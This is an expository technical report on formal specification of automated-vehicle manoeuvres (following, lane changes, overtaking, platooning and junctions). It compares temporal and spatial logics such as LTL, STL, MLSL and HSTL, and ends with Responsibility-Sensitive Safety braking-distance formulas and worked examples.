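# Formal specification of following, lane-changing, overtaking, platooning and crossing manoeuvres for automated vehicles

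## What a formal specification of a driving manoeuvre contains

A formal specification of a driving manoeuvre states, in a logic with exact rules of meaning, what an automated vehicle must and must not do while it follows another car, changes lane, overtakes, drives in a platoon (a close column of vehicles that coordinate their movements) or crosses a junction. Engineers write these specifications so that a computer can check them against a mathematical model of traffic, a planned path or a recorded drive. Most of the rules come from traffic law. United Nations Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires an active system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, whose paper appears in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on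 Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, point out that lawyers cannot look at every test drive, so much of the assessment has to be automated.

### From a sentence of law to something checkable

Section 5(4) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) requires that when a driver moves to the left lane to overtake, "no following road user shall be endangered". Human drivers can apply this rule as written, but a computer needs "endangered" defined in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations. The word does not cover every disturbance. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, a joint work of computer scientists and lawyers, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues read the case law as allowing the overtaker to make the driver behind slow down, provided that driver can do so safely and without a collision.

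Even "overtaking" has no agreed definition. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found no explicit definition in the StVO or in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which many national codes are based. Rizaldi's group defines overtaking as leaving the lane, passing and returning, but German courts have held that passing is enough. A car that passes a lorry and stays in the left lane has therefore overtaken it under the courts' definition but not under Rizaldi's.

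Lawmakers have reasons to leave the wording this imprecise. According to Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, courts must be able to decide cases on incomplete evidence, and precise thresholds would make that harder. A program has no judge to interpret the rule, so a formal specification must supply four things that the wording leaves out: a model of the road, predicates, a formula over time, and assumptions about other drivers.

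The road model defines how a specification represents positions. Maierhofer's group builds roads from lanelets, short drivable segments bounded by a left and a right line, and chains them into lanes. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of cells. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a lane by its road number, start and end coordinates, sideways index and driving direction. The road model limits what every later formula can express. In the grid model, each vehicle occupies exactly one cell, so it can never straddle a lane line. In MakSafe, a vehicle's footprint has length but no width, so a rule about side clearance cannot be expressed.

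A predicate is a statement that is true or false at a single moment. In the interstate rules of Maierhofer and colleagues, two vehicles are "in the same lane" if the sets of lanes they occupy overlap, and one is "in front of" another if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. The second definition ignores lanes, so a car three lanes over can count as in front, and a rule about following therefore needs both predicates. In that paper, *in front of(a, b)* means that *b* is ahead of *a*, although an English reader would expect the opposite.

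The formula then joins predicates with "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and words for time. For the sentence from § 5(4), Rizaldi and colleagues replace "endangered" with a condition on distance and write, in effect: always, if the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose behaviour the rule governs) is beginning to overtake, it has a safe distance to the vehicle behind.

Assumptions about other drivers are the easiest part to overlook, but they can determine whether a manoeuvre counts as safe, as a variation on the worked example in MakSafe shows. The ego vehicle approaches a fork at 5 m/s. Just past the fork there is a car on the left branch, also doing 5 m/s, and a car on the right branch doing 2 m/s. The rule is that any collision must be more than two seconds away. Labzhaniia and colleagues forecast the other cars at constant acceleration, and their program returns "safe" for the left branch and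 a violation for the right. From the positions they give, the gap is 5.5 m in both cases. If the car on the left instead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 1.6 m, and an ego vehicle that holds its speed hits it after about 1.4 seconds. The left branch then violates the same rule from the same starting positions and speeds. The paper states that its verdicts hold only under the assumed forecast.

### Putting time into a formula

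A trace is a sequence of states that records where every vehicle is at each time step. Rizaldi's group calls this sequence a "run" and uses "trace" for the sequence of true and false values that the predicates take along it. Temporal operators let a formula refer to more than one state of a trace. The basic language, linear temporal logic (LTL), has "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Several traffic-rule papers add operators that refer to earlier states, such as "once".

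| Operator | True at a given step when | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| always | the statement holds now and at every later step | The ego vehicle never shares space with another vehicle. |
| eventually | it holds now or at some later step | The ego vehicle reaches the left lane. |
| next | a next step exists and the statement holds there | One step from now the ego vehicle is still in its lane. |
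| until | a second statement comes true at some step, and the first holds at every step before it | The ego vehicle stays behind the lorry until the left lane is free. |
| once | it holds now or held at some earlier step | The car ahead cut in at some point. |

Some of these operators differ from the English words in ways that cause mistakes. If the left lane never becomes free, the "until" example is false, even if the ego vehicle waits the whole time. A "next" formula is false at the last step of a finite trace because no step follows it, so "always, at the next step, the vehicle has moved forward" is false of every finite trace. Tulcan and colleagues define a weaker "next" that is true at the last step.

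These operators can express both safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two vehicles occupying the same space. Once it is violated, no later behaviour can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something wanted eventually happens, such as completing a lane change. No finite part of an infinite trace can refute it, because the lane change might still happen later. But real recordings end, and the temporal-logic papers above mostly work with finite traces, where "eventually" means "before the trace ends". If a recording stops a second too early, a lane change that was in fact successful counts as a failure. A specification usually needs both kinds of property, because a car that stays parked satisfies almost any safety property.

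LTL specifies the order of events but has no explicit measure of time. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, give this as the reason LTL suits only a smaller set of rules. With a fixed time step of 0.1 seconds, LTL can express "three seconds from now" by stacking thirty "next" operators, but the formula is hard to read. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches an interval to each operator, so that "eventually" can become "within ten seconds". The deadline also makes the requirement a safety property, because once ten seconds have passed, the vehicle has either met the requirement or broken the rule.

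The interstate rule on safe distance shows why intervals matter. When another car cuts in, the gap in front of the ego vehicle shrinks even though the ego vehicle has done nothing wrong. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore suspend the rule if a cut-in began within the last few seconds, which gives the ego vehicle time to restore the gap. They express this condition with the operator "once", limited to that interval. Without the interval, a single cut-in would suspend the rule for the rest of the drive.

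Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time bounds, but it works directly on measured quantities such as speed and gap, and it can return a number where LTL returns only true or false. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes this number, the robustness, as the degree to which a vehicle satisfies or violates a rule. If the rule is "the gap is always at least 30 m", the robustness is +2 when the smallest gap in a drive is 32 m and −5 when it is 25 m. A planner can use robustness to choose between two lawful paths.

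### Codification and concretisation

Rizaldi's group distinguishes two easily confused tasks, codification and concretisation. Codification means writing a rule as a logical formula but leaving its predicates undefined. Concretisation means defining those predicates in terms of position, speed, acceleration and road geometry.

§ 4(1) StVO requires drivers to keep a safe distance. Codified, the rule is roughly that, at all times, if a vehicle is in front of the ego vehicle and in its lane, the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance from it. This leaves "safe distance" undefined, so two engineers could both accept the rule and build cars that drive 10 m and 50 m behind the same lorry.

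Disagreement starts with concretisation, when a legal term such as "safe distance" is given an exact meaning. Rizaldi and colleagues define the safe distance as a gap that prevents a collision when the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can and the ego vehicle does the same after a response time. For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with equally good brakes and a response time of one second, the safe distance is 30 m. If the ego vehicle can brake at only 6 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s², it is about 49 m. The law gives none of these figures. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, criticises an earlier verification of a driving controller, by Larsen and colleagues, for setting the safe distance at 5 m. Even a flawless machine verification against that number shows that the controller is safe only if 5 m is a safe distance.

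Westhofen and colleagues worked through the StVO rules relevant to motorway driving with a law firm and a car manufacturer. Of the more than 600 terms they needed, fewer than 60 could not be completely defined. Yet only 62% of the rules they formalised were complete, because the rest depended on one of those terms. In § 4(1), the problem is the word "generally", which allows exceptions, such as driving in a convoy, that nobody can list completely in advance.

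Maierhofer and colleagues use "concretising" to mean restating a rule precisely in ordinary language before expressing it in logic, so that lawyers can check the restatement. This report uses the word in Rizaldi's sense instead.

### Three ways to check a specification

Model checking automatically searches the behaviours that a traffic model allows and checks them against a formula. It normally returns either confirmation that every behaviour satisfies the formula or a counterexample, which is a trace that violates it. The checker that Tulcan and colleagues built instead returns the traces that satisfy the formula, given a grid, a maximum trace length and optional assumptions about how vehicles move. Such a trace can serve as a plan or a test case, but it shows only that the manoeuvre can go well. Showing that it cannot go badly requires searching for traces that violate the safety property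 and finding none. Either search quickly becomes large. For example, two vehicles moving without restriction on a single lane of 18 cells have about 34 million possible traces of three steps.

In theorem proving, the user supplies definitions, a claim and usually a good deal of guidance, and the result is a proof that a computer has checked step by step. A proof can cover infinitely many speeds and gaps at once, whereas a search has to stop somewhere. Rizaldi and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove their safe-distance test sound and complete, meaning that within their braking model it returns "safe" exactly when the two vehicles never collide. A stalled proof attempt is less informative than a failed check in model checking, because the software may offer no counterexample to show whether the claim is false or the user has missed a step.

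Monitoring checks a single trajectory, recorded or planned, against a formula. It returns a verdict, or a robustness value if the formula is in STL, that applies only to that trajectory. Monitoring takes little enough computation to use on real traffic, and Maierhofer's group ran its interstate rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. It also combines well with proof. Rizaldi's group generated its monitor's code from the definitions in Isabelle, which makes it less likely that a programming error will cause the running test to differ from the proved one.

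### Rules that hold because nothing happened

A formula is vacuously satisfied when it is true only because the situation it governs never arises. In these logics, "if *a* then *b*" means "not *a*, or *b*". Under the rule "whenever the vehicle overtakes, the gap behind is safe", a vehicle that never overtakes makes "not *a*" true at every step, so it satisfies the rule whatever the gap behind it.

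Measuring violations as a share of a whole recording can badly understate how often drivers break a rule that applies only briefly. Esterle and colleagues applied their rules to recordings of dense merging traffic in Germany and China and counted violations in two ways. One rule requires a safe distance to the rear vehicle during a lane change, which they define as lasting a single instant. Violations of this rule were close to zero as a share of the whole recording, but roughly one in four as a share of the moments when a vehicle was changing lane.

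Legal exceptions also make a rule more likely to hold vacuously. Esterle and colleagues add the negation of each exception to the "if" part of the rule, and each addition leaves fewer situations in which the rule can fail. Contradictory assumptions in model checking or a proof have a more drastic effect, because no behaviour satisfies them and every rule therefore holds. One remedy is to report how often the "if" part was true. Another is to add a liveness property, such as a requirement that the vehicle eventually overtakes.

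### What each manoeuvre demands

The five manoeuvres require different features of a logic, and a language that can easily express one may be unable to express another.

| Manoeuvre | What the logic must say about space | What it must say about time | What it must say about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | One lane and a distance along it | The distance is always safe, with time to recover after a cut-in | How hard the vehicle ahead can brake |
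| Changing lane | Free space in the neighbouring lane, beside and behind as well as ahead | The space stays free until the change is complete | Whether anyone else is moving into the same space |
| Overtaking | Two lanes, and which vehicle is ahead | Phases in a fixed order: out, past, back | How the overtaken vehicle and the traffic behind behave |
| Platooning | Positions of many vehicles, in a number that can change | Joining and leaving in agreed steps | Messages: who asked, who agreed |
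| Crossing | Space that several paths share | Who enters first, and when the space is clear again | Priority |

Following is the simplest manoeuvre to specify because nearly all the motion is along one line. Overtaking is the first whose formula must keep track of an earlier state, since "back" refers to a lane that the vehicle left several seconds earlier.

Platoons are difficult to specify partly because of the number of vehicles and partly because the vehicles may coordinate by radio. The formula that Tulcan and colleagues use for joining a platoon names every member and lets the ego vehicle move into an empty cell directly behind one of them, but it includes no messages. That is adequate for describing movement. However, a platoon that coordinates its gaps by radio can also fail because a message arrives late or two vehicles receive permission for the same gap, and positions alone do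 not reveal either fault until the vehicles are already close.

The predicates used for motorways do not work at junctions, where two cars on a collision course arrive in different lanes and neither is meaningfully ahead of the other. Geometry also does not determine which car goes first. Maierhofer and colleagues handle priority in their intersection rules by giving each traffic sign a number for each turning direction, so that a vehicle with priority 5 goes before one with priority 2. They also label each lanelet as incoming, outgoing or oncoming relative to a given vehicle. To keep the rules manageable, they leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police officers' signals, and assume that the ego vehicle has a clear view across the junction.

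## Logics that describe where vehicles are

The core of any rule about overtaking is that a car that was ahead of the ego vehicle is now behind it. This is awkward to write in plain LTL, which treats each predicate as a single unit, so an engineer must add a separate pair of propositions for every car, such as *ahead-B* and *behind-B* for car B. With one known car, the formula is manageable because it only has to state that *ahead-B* was once true and *behind-B* is true now. With "some car", it becomes a list with an entry for every car that might appear.

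LTL has no built-in geometry. It allows a state in which *ahead-B* and *behind-B* are both true, unless the engineer forbids it. For 20 vehicles, the rule "if x is ahead of y and y is ahead of z, then x is ahead of z" has to be written as 6,840 separate assumptions.

"The ego vehicle is back in the lane it left" poses a different difficulty because it requires remembering which lane the vehicle left. An LTL formula can list the possible lanes (the vehicle was in lane 1, then it was not, and now it is again; or the same for lane 2), but it cannot list every position along a road.

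A logic for manoeuvres must therefore be able to represent places, name vehicles and keep some form of memory. Multi-lane spatial logic (MLSL) represents places as stretches of lane, hybrid spatiotemporal logic (HSTL) as cells, and the interstate rules as coordinates, so each has a different way of expressing even a simple statement such as "another car is directly ahead in my lane".

### Stretches of lane: MLSL

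*An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) introduced MLSL for motorways on which all cars drive in the same direction. It starts from a traffic snapshot, which records the position, speed and acceleration of every car on the road at one instant, along with the sets of lanes each car reserves and claims. A reservation is the stretch of lane that a car occupies or needs in order to stop. A claim is a stretch of the same length in a neighbouring lane and works like a turn signal. Both stretches extend forwards from the car's position, which marks its rear end.

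A snapshot can change in six ways. Time can pass, and every car then moves according to its speed and acceleration. A car can also change its acceleration, make a claim, withdraw a claim, turn a claim into a reservation, or give up all its reservations but one. Linker and Hilscher (2015), in *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, add conditions to exclude odd snapshots. Each car must reserve one or two lanes and claim at most one, a claimed lane must be next to the car's reserved lane, and a car with two reservations cannot hold a claim.

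Formulas describe only a view, which consists of a block of neighbouring lanes, an interval of road and the car that owns the view. The standard view extends equally far in both directions, and Hilscher and colleagues make that distance long enough for a car at top speed to stop within it even under the weakest braking. A separate sensor function gives the length of each car as the owner perceives it. In one version, the owner perceives every car's safety envelope, meaning the car's body plus its braking distance. In the other, more realistic version, the owner perceives its own envelope but only the body length of other cars.

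Three atoms describe what a view contains, and each requires the view to span exactly one lane and have nonzero length. *free* is true if no reservation or claim lies inside the view. *re(c)* is true if car c's reservation covers the whole view, and *cl(c)* is true if c's claim does. Since *re(c)* holds on any piece of c's reservation, *re(ego)* and *re(c)* are both true of some piece of road exactly when the two reservations overlap.

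The two "chop" operators split a view. The horizontal chop, φ₁ ⌢ φ₂, is true if some point along the road divides the view so that φ₁ holds of the rear part and φ₂ of the front part. The vertical chop, which the papers write by stacking one formula on top of another, divides the view between two lanes. Together they define the abbreviation ⟨φ⟩, "somewhere φ": some rectangular piece of the view satisfies φ. The test statement then becomes

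∃c: ⟨re(ego) ⌢ free ⌢ re(c)⟩

The formula means that, somewhere in the view, part of the ego vehicle's reservation is followed by free space and then by the reservation of some car c. An example from Linker and Hilscher, in which E is the ego vehicle, shows how to evaluate it.

| Car | Position | Speed | Perceived length | Reserves | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (ego) | 14 | 11 | 13 | lane 2 | lane 1 |
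| A | 28 | 8 | 10 | lanes 1 and 2 | none |
| B | 3.5 | 14 | 11.5 | lane 1 | none |
| C | 2 | 4 | 7 | lane 3 | none |

E's view covers lanes 1 and 2 from position 12 to 42. In lane 2, E's reservation runs from 14 to 27 and A's from 28 to 38. Cutting the stretch of lane 2 from 14 to 38 at 27 and 28 gives three pieces that satisfy *re(ego)*, *free* and *re(A)* in that order, so the formula is true with A as the car ahead.

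In lane 1, however, E's claim runs from 14 to 27 and B's reservation reaches up to 15, so ⟨cl(ego) ∧ re(B)⟩ is true. If E changed lane now, its reservation would overlap B's. The model still allows the transition that turns E's claim into a reservation. Because the model permits unsafe moves, a controller has to prevent them, and the proof about lane changes starts from this requirement.

The formula for "directly ahead" requires the space between E and A to be *free*, which excludes claims as well as reservations. The formula therefore becomes false when a third car signals into the gap, even if no car has moved. *Free* space must also have some length, so the formula is false when the two reservations touch or overlap. An engineer who read its negation as "nobody is ahead" would therefore be wrong when the car ahead is too close.

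The abbreviation *cc* has opposite meanings in different papers. Hilscher and colleagues define *cc*, the collision check, as "no other car's reservation overlaps mine". *Space for Traffic Manoeuvres* (Olderog, 2017) defines it as "some other car's reservation overlaps mine", and therefore expresses safety as "not *cc*". Copying a formula that contains *cc* from one work into the other reverses its meaning.

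Linker and Hilscher also changed the logic's definition of visible reservations to correct what they call a "technical mistake" in the earlier version, which they do not explain further. The printed definitions suggest the mistake was that the 2011 version did not limit a car's set of lanes to those in the view. The atom *re(c)* requires the lanes that c reserves, as the view records them, to be exactly the view's one lane. A car halfway through a lane change reserves two lanes, so on a literal reading *re(c)* was false of it everywhere. Its space was then neither free nor reserved, and a collision check would have missed the car. The 2015 definition keeps only the lanes inside the view, which makes the atom true in each of the two lanes separately.

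### Adding length and time

Basic MLSL can express the order of stretches of road but not their length. Hilscher, Linker and Olderog (2013) found in *Proving Safety of Traffic Manoeuvres on Country Roads* that they needed to measure length once traffic ran in both directions. Extended MLSL (EMLSL), the subject of Linker and Hilscher's paper, has a term ℓ for the length of a view and a term ω for its number of lanes. In the example above, ⟨re(ego) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ = 1) ⌢ re(A)⟩ is true because one unit of road lies between the two reservations.

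Length also allows a formula for "directly ahead" that ignores turn signals:

∃c: ⟨re(ego) ⌢ (ℓ > 0 ∧ ¬⟨∃d: re(d)⟩) ⌢ re(c)⟩

The middle piece must now have nonzero length and contain no reservation, but it may contain claims. The formula is still false when reservations touch.

EMLSL also adds operators for change. One means "after every reservation that car c could make", others do the same for claims and withdrawals, and another means "after any amount of time, however the cars accelerate". Linker and Hilscher use the last one to specify a distance controller. If the ego vehicle has free space in front of it in a lane with x lanes on one side and y on the other, it must still have free space in front of it in that lane after any amount of time. The variables x and y identify the lane. If the specification used only "somewhere" instead, a car with reservations in two lanes could satisfy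 it by having free space first in one lane and later only in the other.

These operators do not measure how much time passes. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (Bischopink, 2023) describes Timed MLSL (TMLSL), which puts spatial formulas where a temporal logic would have simple propositions. It has the temporal operators "until" and "since", and two more that measure time. The first compares a given number with the time until a formula next becomes true, and the second compares it with the time since the formula was last true.

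In Bischopink's example, a formula requires that if the free space between cars A and B is 21 units, exactly 5 time units pass until it is next 15 units. If A is behind B and closes in at a steady 1.2 units per time unit, the gap reaches 15 at time 5 and the formula is true. If A closes in faster, reaches a gap of 15 at time 4, comes a little closer and drops back to 15 at time 5, the formula is false, because the gap first reached 15 at time 4. Requiring only that the gap be 15 at time 5, whatever happens before, takes a different formula.

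More often, a rule needs a deadline. *Space and Time for Traffic Manoeuvres* (Olderog and Bischopink, 2023) gives car A the rule that when another car's claim overlaps A's own reservation or claim, the overlap must end in less than two time units. A is in lane 2 at position 0 with speed 13, and E is in lane 1 at position 10 with speed 9. E announces that it will claim lane 2 at time 3.5. At that time A will be at 45.5 and E at 41.5, and E's claim will overlap A's reservation. By time 3.75, A will be at 48.75 and E at 43.75, and the overlap will have ended. The software in car A calculates this in advance and allows the plan. Untimed MLSL cannot distinguish an overlap that lasts a quarter of a time unit from one that lasts much longer.

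### Cells with names: HSTL

Tulcan and colleagues replace continuous positions with a rectangular grid, in which columns are lanes and rows are numbered forwards along the road. A state places each named vehicle in one cell and assigns each proposition, such as "hazard", the set of cells where it is true.

Every formula has a viewpoint, which is also a cell. *Front* φ is true if there is a cell in front of the viewpoint and φ is true there, and *Back*, *Left* and *Right* work the same way. These operators move the viewpoint but not the vehicles. Each gives false if the move would leave the grid, so "not *Back* true" holds only in the rearmost row and can be used to fix a starting position.

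A vehicle's name is a nominal, and it is true at the viewpoint if that vehicle is in the cell. In most hybrid logics a nominal names an entire state of the world. In HSTL it names a place, and the place changes as the vehicle moves, an idea that Tulcan and colleagues developed from MLSL. The operator @v, "at v", moves the viewpoint to v's current cell. The paper calls the ego vehicle SV and the other vehicle POV; with *ego* and *B* instead, the test statement is

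@ego Front B

This is true only if B is in the next cell. For a car further ahead, HSTL has ⟨Front⟩ B, which means "B is in some cell ahead in this column", but that is also true when a third car is in between. On a grid of three rows, with a third car C, the formula for "B is ahead with no car in between" is @ego (Front B ∨ (Front Front B ∧ ¬Front C)). HSTL has no equivalent of MLSL's "some car c", so a rule about any car ahead needs a clause for each named vehicle.

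HSTL gets its memory from the binder, ↓v, which stores the viewpoint's current cell under the name v. Unlike a vehicle's name, v then refers to the same cell in every state. With the binder, the remark about the car that used to be ahead can include a return to the original lane:

@ego (Front B ∧ ↓v ◇ @ego (Back B ∧ ⟨Back⟩ v))

The symbol ◇ means "eventually". The formula requires B to be directly ahead of the ego vehicle now. In some later state, B must be directly behind the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle's original cell must be somewhere behind it in the same column. For example, in a 3 by 3 grid with cells written as (row, column), B is a broken-down lorry at (2,2). The ego vehicle starts behind B at (1,2), passes on the left through (2,1), and ends at (3,2).

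1. Start from any viewpoint, say (3,3), in state 0. The first @ego moves it to (1,2).
2. *Front B* tests the cell ahead, (2,2). B is there, so the first half is true.
3. ↓v stores (1,2) as v.
4. ◇ tries the states one after another. In each of them the inner @ego moves the viewpoint to the ego vehicle's cell in that state, and the two remaining tests start from there.

| State | Ego vehicle | B | v | *Back B* | ⟨*Back*⟩ *v* |
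|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,2) | (2,2) | (1,2) | false, as no cell lies behind | false |
| 1 | (2,1) | (2,2) | (1,2) | false, as (1,1) is empty | false, as v is in another column |
| 2 | (3,2) | (2,2) | (1,2) | true | true |

State 2 satisfies both conditions, so the formula is true. Without the part about v, the formula would also be true for a trace in which both vehicles had meanwhile moved into the right-hand lane.

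The order of "at" and "eventually" matters because a vehicle's name refers to a different cell once the vehicle has moved. Tulcan and colleagues prove this with a trace of two states, in which the ego vehicle drives from (1,2) onto a permanent hazard at (2,2). "Eventually, at ego, hazard" is true because the ego vehicle is on the hazard in the second state. "At ego, eventually hazard" is false because "ego" is fixed to the vehicle's cell in the first state, (1,2), where no hazard ever appears. Conversely, if the only hazard is a load that falls onto (1,2) just after the ego vehicle has left, the second formula is true and the first is false.

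The same mistake can make a safety property wrong. "Always, at ego, not B" means that the two vehicles never share a cell. "At ego, always not B" means that B never enters the cell where the ego vehicle started, so B violates the property when it drives over that cell, even if it is following at a safe distance. The four moves don't have this problem. *Front* and "eventually" can be swapped because a step forward on the grid is the same step at any time.

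Even the correctly ordered property covers only the listed states. The basic semantics does not connect a vehicle's cell in one state with its cell in the next, so the ego vehicle can jump from row 1 to row 3 while B stands in row 2 of the same lane, and "always, at ego, not B" stays true. To exclude such jumps, Tulcan and colleagues let the user add motion assumptions, such as that a vehicle moves forward one cell or stays put. The binder can also express these assumptions, by storing the current cell, going to the next state, and requiring the stored cell to be directly behind the vehicle or underneath it. The semantics also requires every vehicle to have a cell in every state. No vehicle can therefore leave the grid, and one that advances at every step can do so for at most as many states as the grid has rows.

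### Coordinates and predicates: lanelets

Maierhofer and colleagues represent a vehicle's state in the interstate rules with numbers, including its distance along a reference path, its sideways offset from that path, its speed, acceleration and orientation. These numbers don't appear in the temporal formula. A program first evaluates the predicates and passes only their truth values to the monitor. The predicate *in same lane*(x, y) is defined as lanes(x) ∩ lanes(y) ≠ ∅, where lanes(x) contains the lane of every lanelet whose area overlaps the footprint of vehicle x. The predicate *in front of*(x, y), with y ahead, is defined as front(x) < rear(y). A lane is a chain of lanelets that ends at forks, at merges and where the type of road changes, for example from access ramp to main carriageway.

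Since a footprint has width, a vehicle on a lane line is in two lanes at once. The relation "in same lane" is therefore not transitive. If a van straddles the line between two lanes, a lorry in the right lane and a car in the left lane are both in the same lane as the van, but not as each other.

Neither predicate excludes a third car in between. The interstate rule on safe distance can do without that, because it applies to every vehicle ahead in the lane. For "directly ahead" an engineer has to add a condition:

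in same lane(ego, o) ∧ in front of(ego, o) ∧ there is no vehicle p with in same lane(ego, p) ∧ in front of(ego, p) ∧ in front of(p, o)

The lanelet formula fails when the ego vehicle itself straddles a line. Suppose p is 20 m ahead in the left lane and o is 30 m ahead in the right lane. The formula rejects o because p is nearer, although nothing is between the ego vehicle and o. MLSL avoids this error because the three pieces of its formula must all lie in one lane. The lanelet version needs a further predicate that compares vehicles lane by lane.

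A more recent approach makes the lane an argument of the predicate. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the predicate gap_lon(ego, att; L) is the distance in metres along lane L from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of another vehicle, the "attacker". A positive value means the attacker is ahead. Formulas refer to vehicles by role instead of by name, and one role can cover several vehicles. A condition on such a role must hold for every vehicle in it, and its robustness is the lowest robustness among those vehicles. For example, "the gap to the surrounding vehicles is above 5 m" requires every gap to exceed 5 m, and its negation holds if at least one gap does not.

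Labzhaniia and colleagues also use real coordinates, but they join lanes into a directed graph that links each lane to those a vehicle can enter next. A program can then apply a rule across a fork, whereas Maierhofer's chain of lanelets ends there.

### What each representation hides

| | MLSL | HSTL | Lanelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a vehicle is | A stretch of one or two lanes | One cell | A footprint with coordinates |
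| "Some car" | ∃c in the formula | One clause for each name | A quantifier inside a predicate, or one check per vehicle |
| Memory | Variables in EMLSL, "since" in TMLSL | The binder stores a cell | "Once" recalls that a predicate was true |
| Speed and braking | Inside the length of the reservation | Absent, apart from cells per step | Numbers inside the predicates |

The scene with E and A illustrates these differences. If each car is 5 units long, 8 of the 13 units in E's reservation are braking distance. In MLSL, one unit of free road separates the two reservations. With coordinates, the gap between the bumpers is 9 units, and the speeds, 11 and 8, are available separately. On a grid with cells 7 units long, one empty cell separates the cars, and someone has to assign A, which is between two lanes, to lane 1 or lane 2.

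If E's speed doubles to 22 and nothing else changes, the grid stays the same, so every HSTL formula about this single state keeps its truth value. HSTL can represent the higher speed only by letting E cover more cells per step later in the trace. In MLSL, if braking distance grows with the square of speed, it rises from 8 to 32 units. E's reservation then reaches position 51 and overlaps A's, and the collision check fails at once. In the lanelet version, "in front of" is still true, and a separate predicate, "keeps safe distance", has to detect the problem.

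Whether an MLSL proof ensures safety on the road depends on the length of the reservation, which is set outside the logic. Hilscher and colleagues acknowledge that MLSL does not itself include the assumption that a reservation covers the braking distance. If an engineer computes braking distances for a dry road and it rains, every proof about reservations remains valid, but the cars can still collide. Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski, in *Linking Discrete and Continuous Models, Applied to Traffic Manoeuvrers*, address this gap with linking predicates, which connect the spatial formulas to equations of motion. In Olderog's version for the car in front, "no collision ahead" follows if the computed safe distance is smaller than the measured distance. The implication holds only in that direction, so a sensor reading can establish the spatial formula, but the formula does not determine the distance.

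A second assumption, implicit in the sensor function, is about what each car can perceive. Linker (2017), in *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, formalised a later version of the logic in Isabelle with the type of sensor as a parameter. Linker first proved safety for a restrictive definition of the sensors, then relaxed that definition and had to amend the constraints on the controllers so that safety still held.

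HSTL's coarseness is partly deliberate. Tulcan and colleagues intend it for high-level plans, such as which lane to take and which vehicle to follow, and leave speeds and exact positions to the software that carries out the plan. That software must then make the vehicles move as the trace on the grid specifies. They have not yet connected HSTL to such software.

Lanelet formulas leave the least detail implicit, but they can look simpler than they are. The interstate rule against stopping exempts a vehicle "in congestion", and the formula contains only that phrase. The definition, elsewhere in the paper, requires at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane at no more than 2.78 m/s (10 km/h). The first three cars in a traffic jam are therefore not in congestion. The second and third may still stop, because the rule makes a separate exception for a vehicle behind a standing one. The front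 car has no exception, so it breaks the rule if it stops for a fallen tree. A lawyer who checks only the temporal formula will miss this, and an engineer can change the outcome by editing one number in the definition without changing the formula.

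## Safe following and the distance that makes it safe

A rule for safe following has to determine, from the two vehicles' current positions and speeds alone, whether the ego vehicle could still stop in time if the car ahead began braking as hard as it can.

### Two braking vehicles

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds and v²/(2b) metres. At 30 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops after 3.75 seconds and 56.25 m.

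Suppose the leader brakes at rate b_f from speed v_f. The follower, at speed v_r, carries on unchanged for a response time ρ and then brakes at rate b_r. The leader comes to rest v_f²/(2b_f) beyond its present position, and the follower needs v_r ρ + v_r²/(2b_r). The follower therefore stops behind the leader if the gap between their bumpers satisfies

gap > v_r ρ + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

The last term is the distance the leader travels before it stops. If the leader is already stationary, this term is zero, and the gap must be at least the follower's whole stopping distance.

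### The RSS distance and the proper response

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, rests on this calculation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, make it more cautious by letting the follower accelerate during the response time:

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)}

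| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and the front car | 30 m/s each |
| ρ | Longest time before the rear car begins to brake | 1 s |
| a_accel | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Least braking that the rear car then applies | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking that the front car may apply | 8 m/s² |

With the example values, the rear car covers 31 m during its response time, reaches 32 m/s, and needs another 128 m to stop. The front car stops within 56.25 m, so the safe distance is about 103 m. If the rear car did not accelerate during its response time, the safe distance would be 86 m. Only 1 m of the difference is travelled during the response time, and the rest comes from braking from a higher speed.

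Papers define b_min differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define it as the minimum braking that the rear car must apply. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes it as the maximum comfortable braking, and Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, as the car's minimum braking capability. For a car that brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² and can always manage 8 m/s², Hasuo's definition gives a safe distance of 103 m in the example, and that of Koopman and colleagues gives 39 m.

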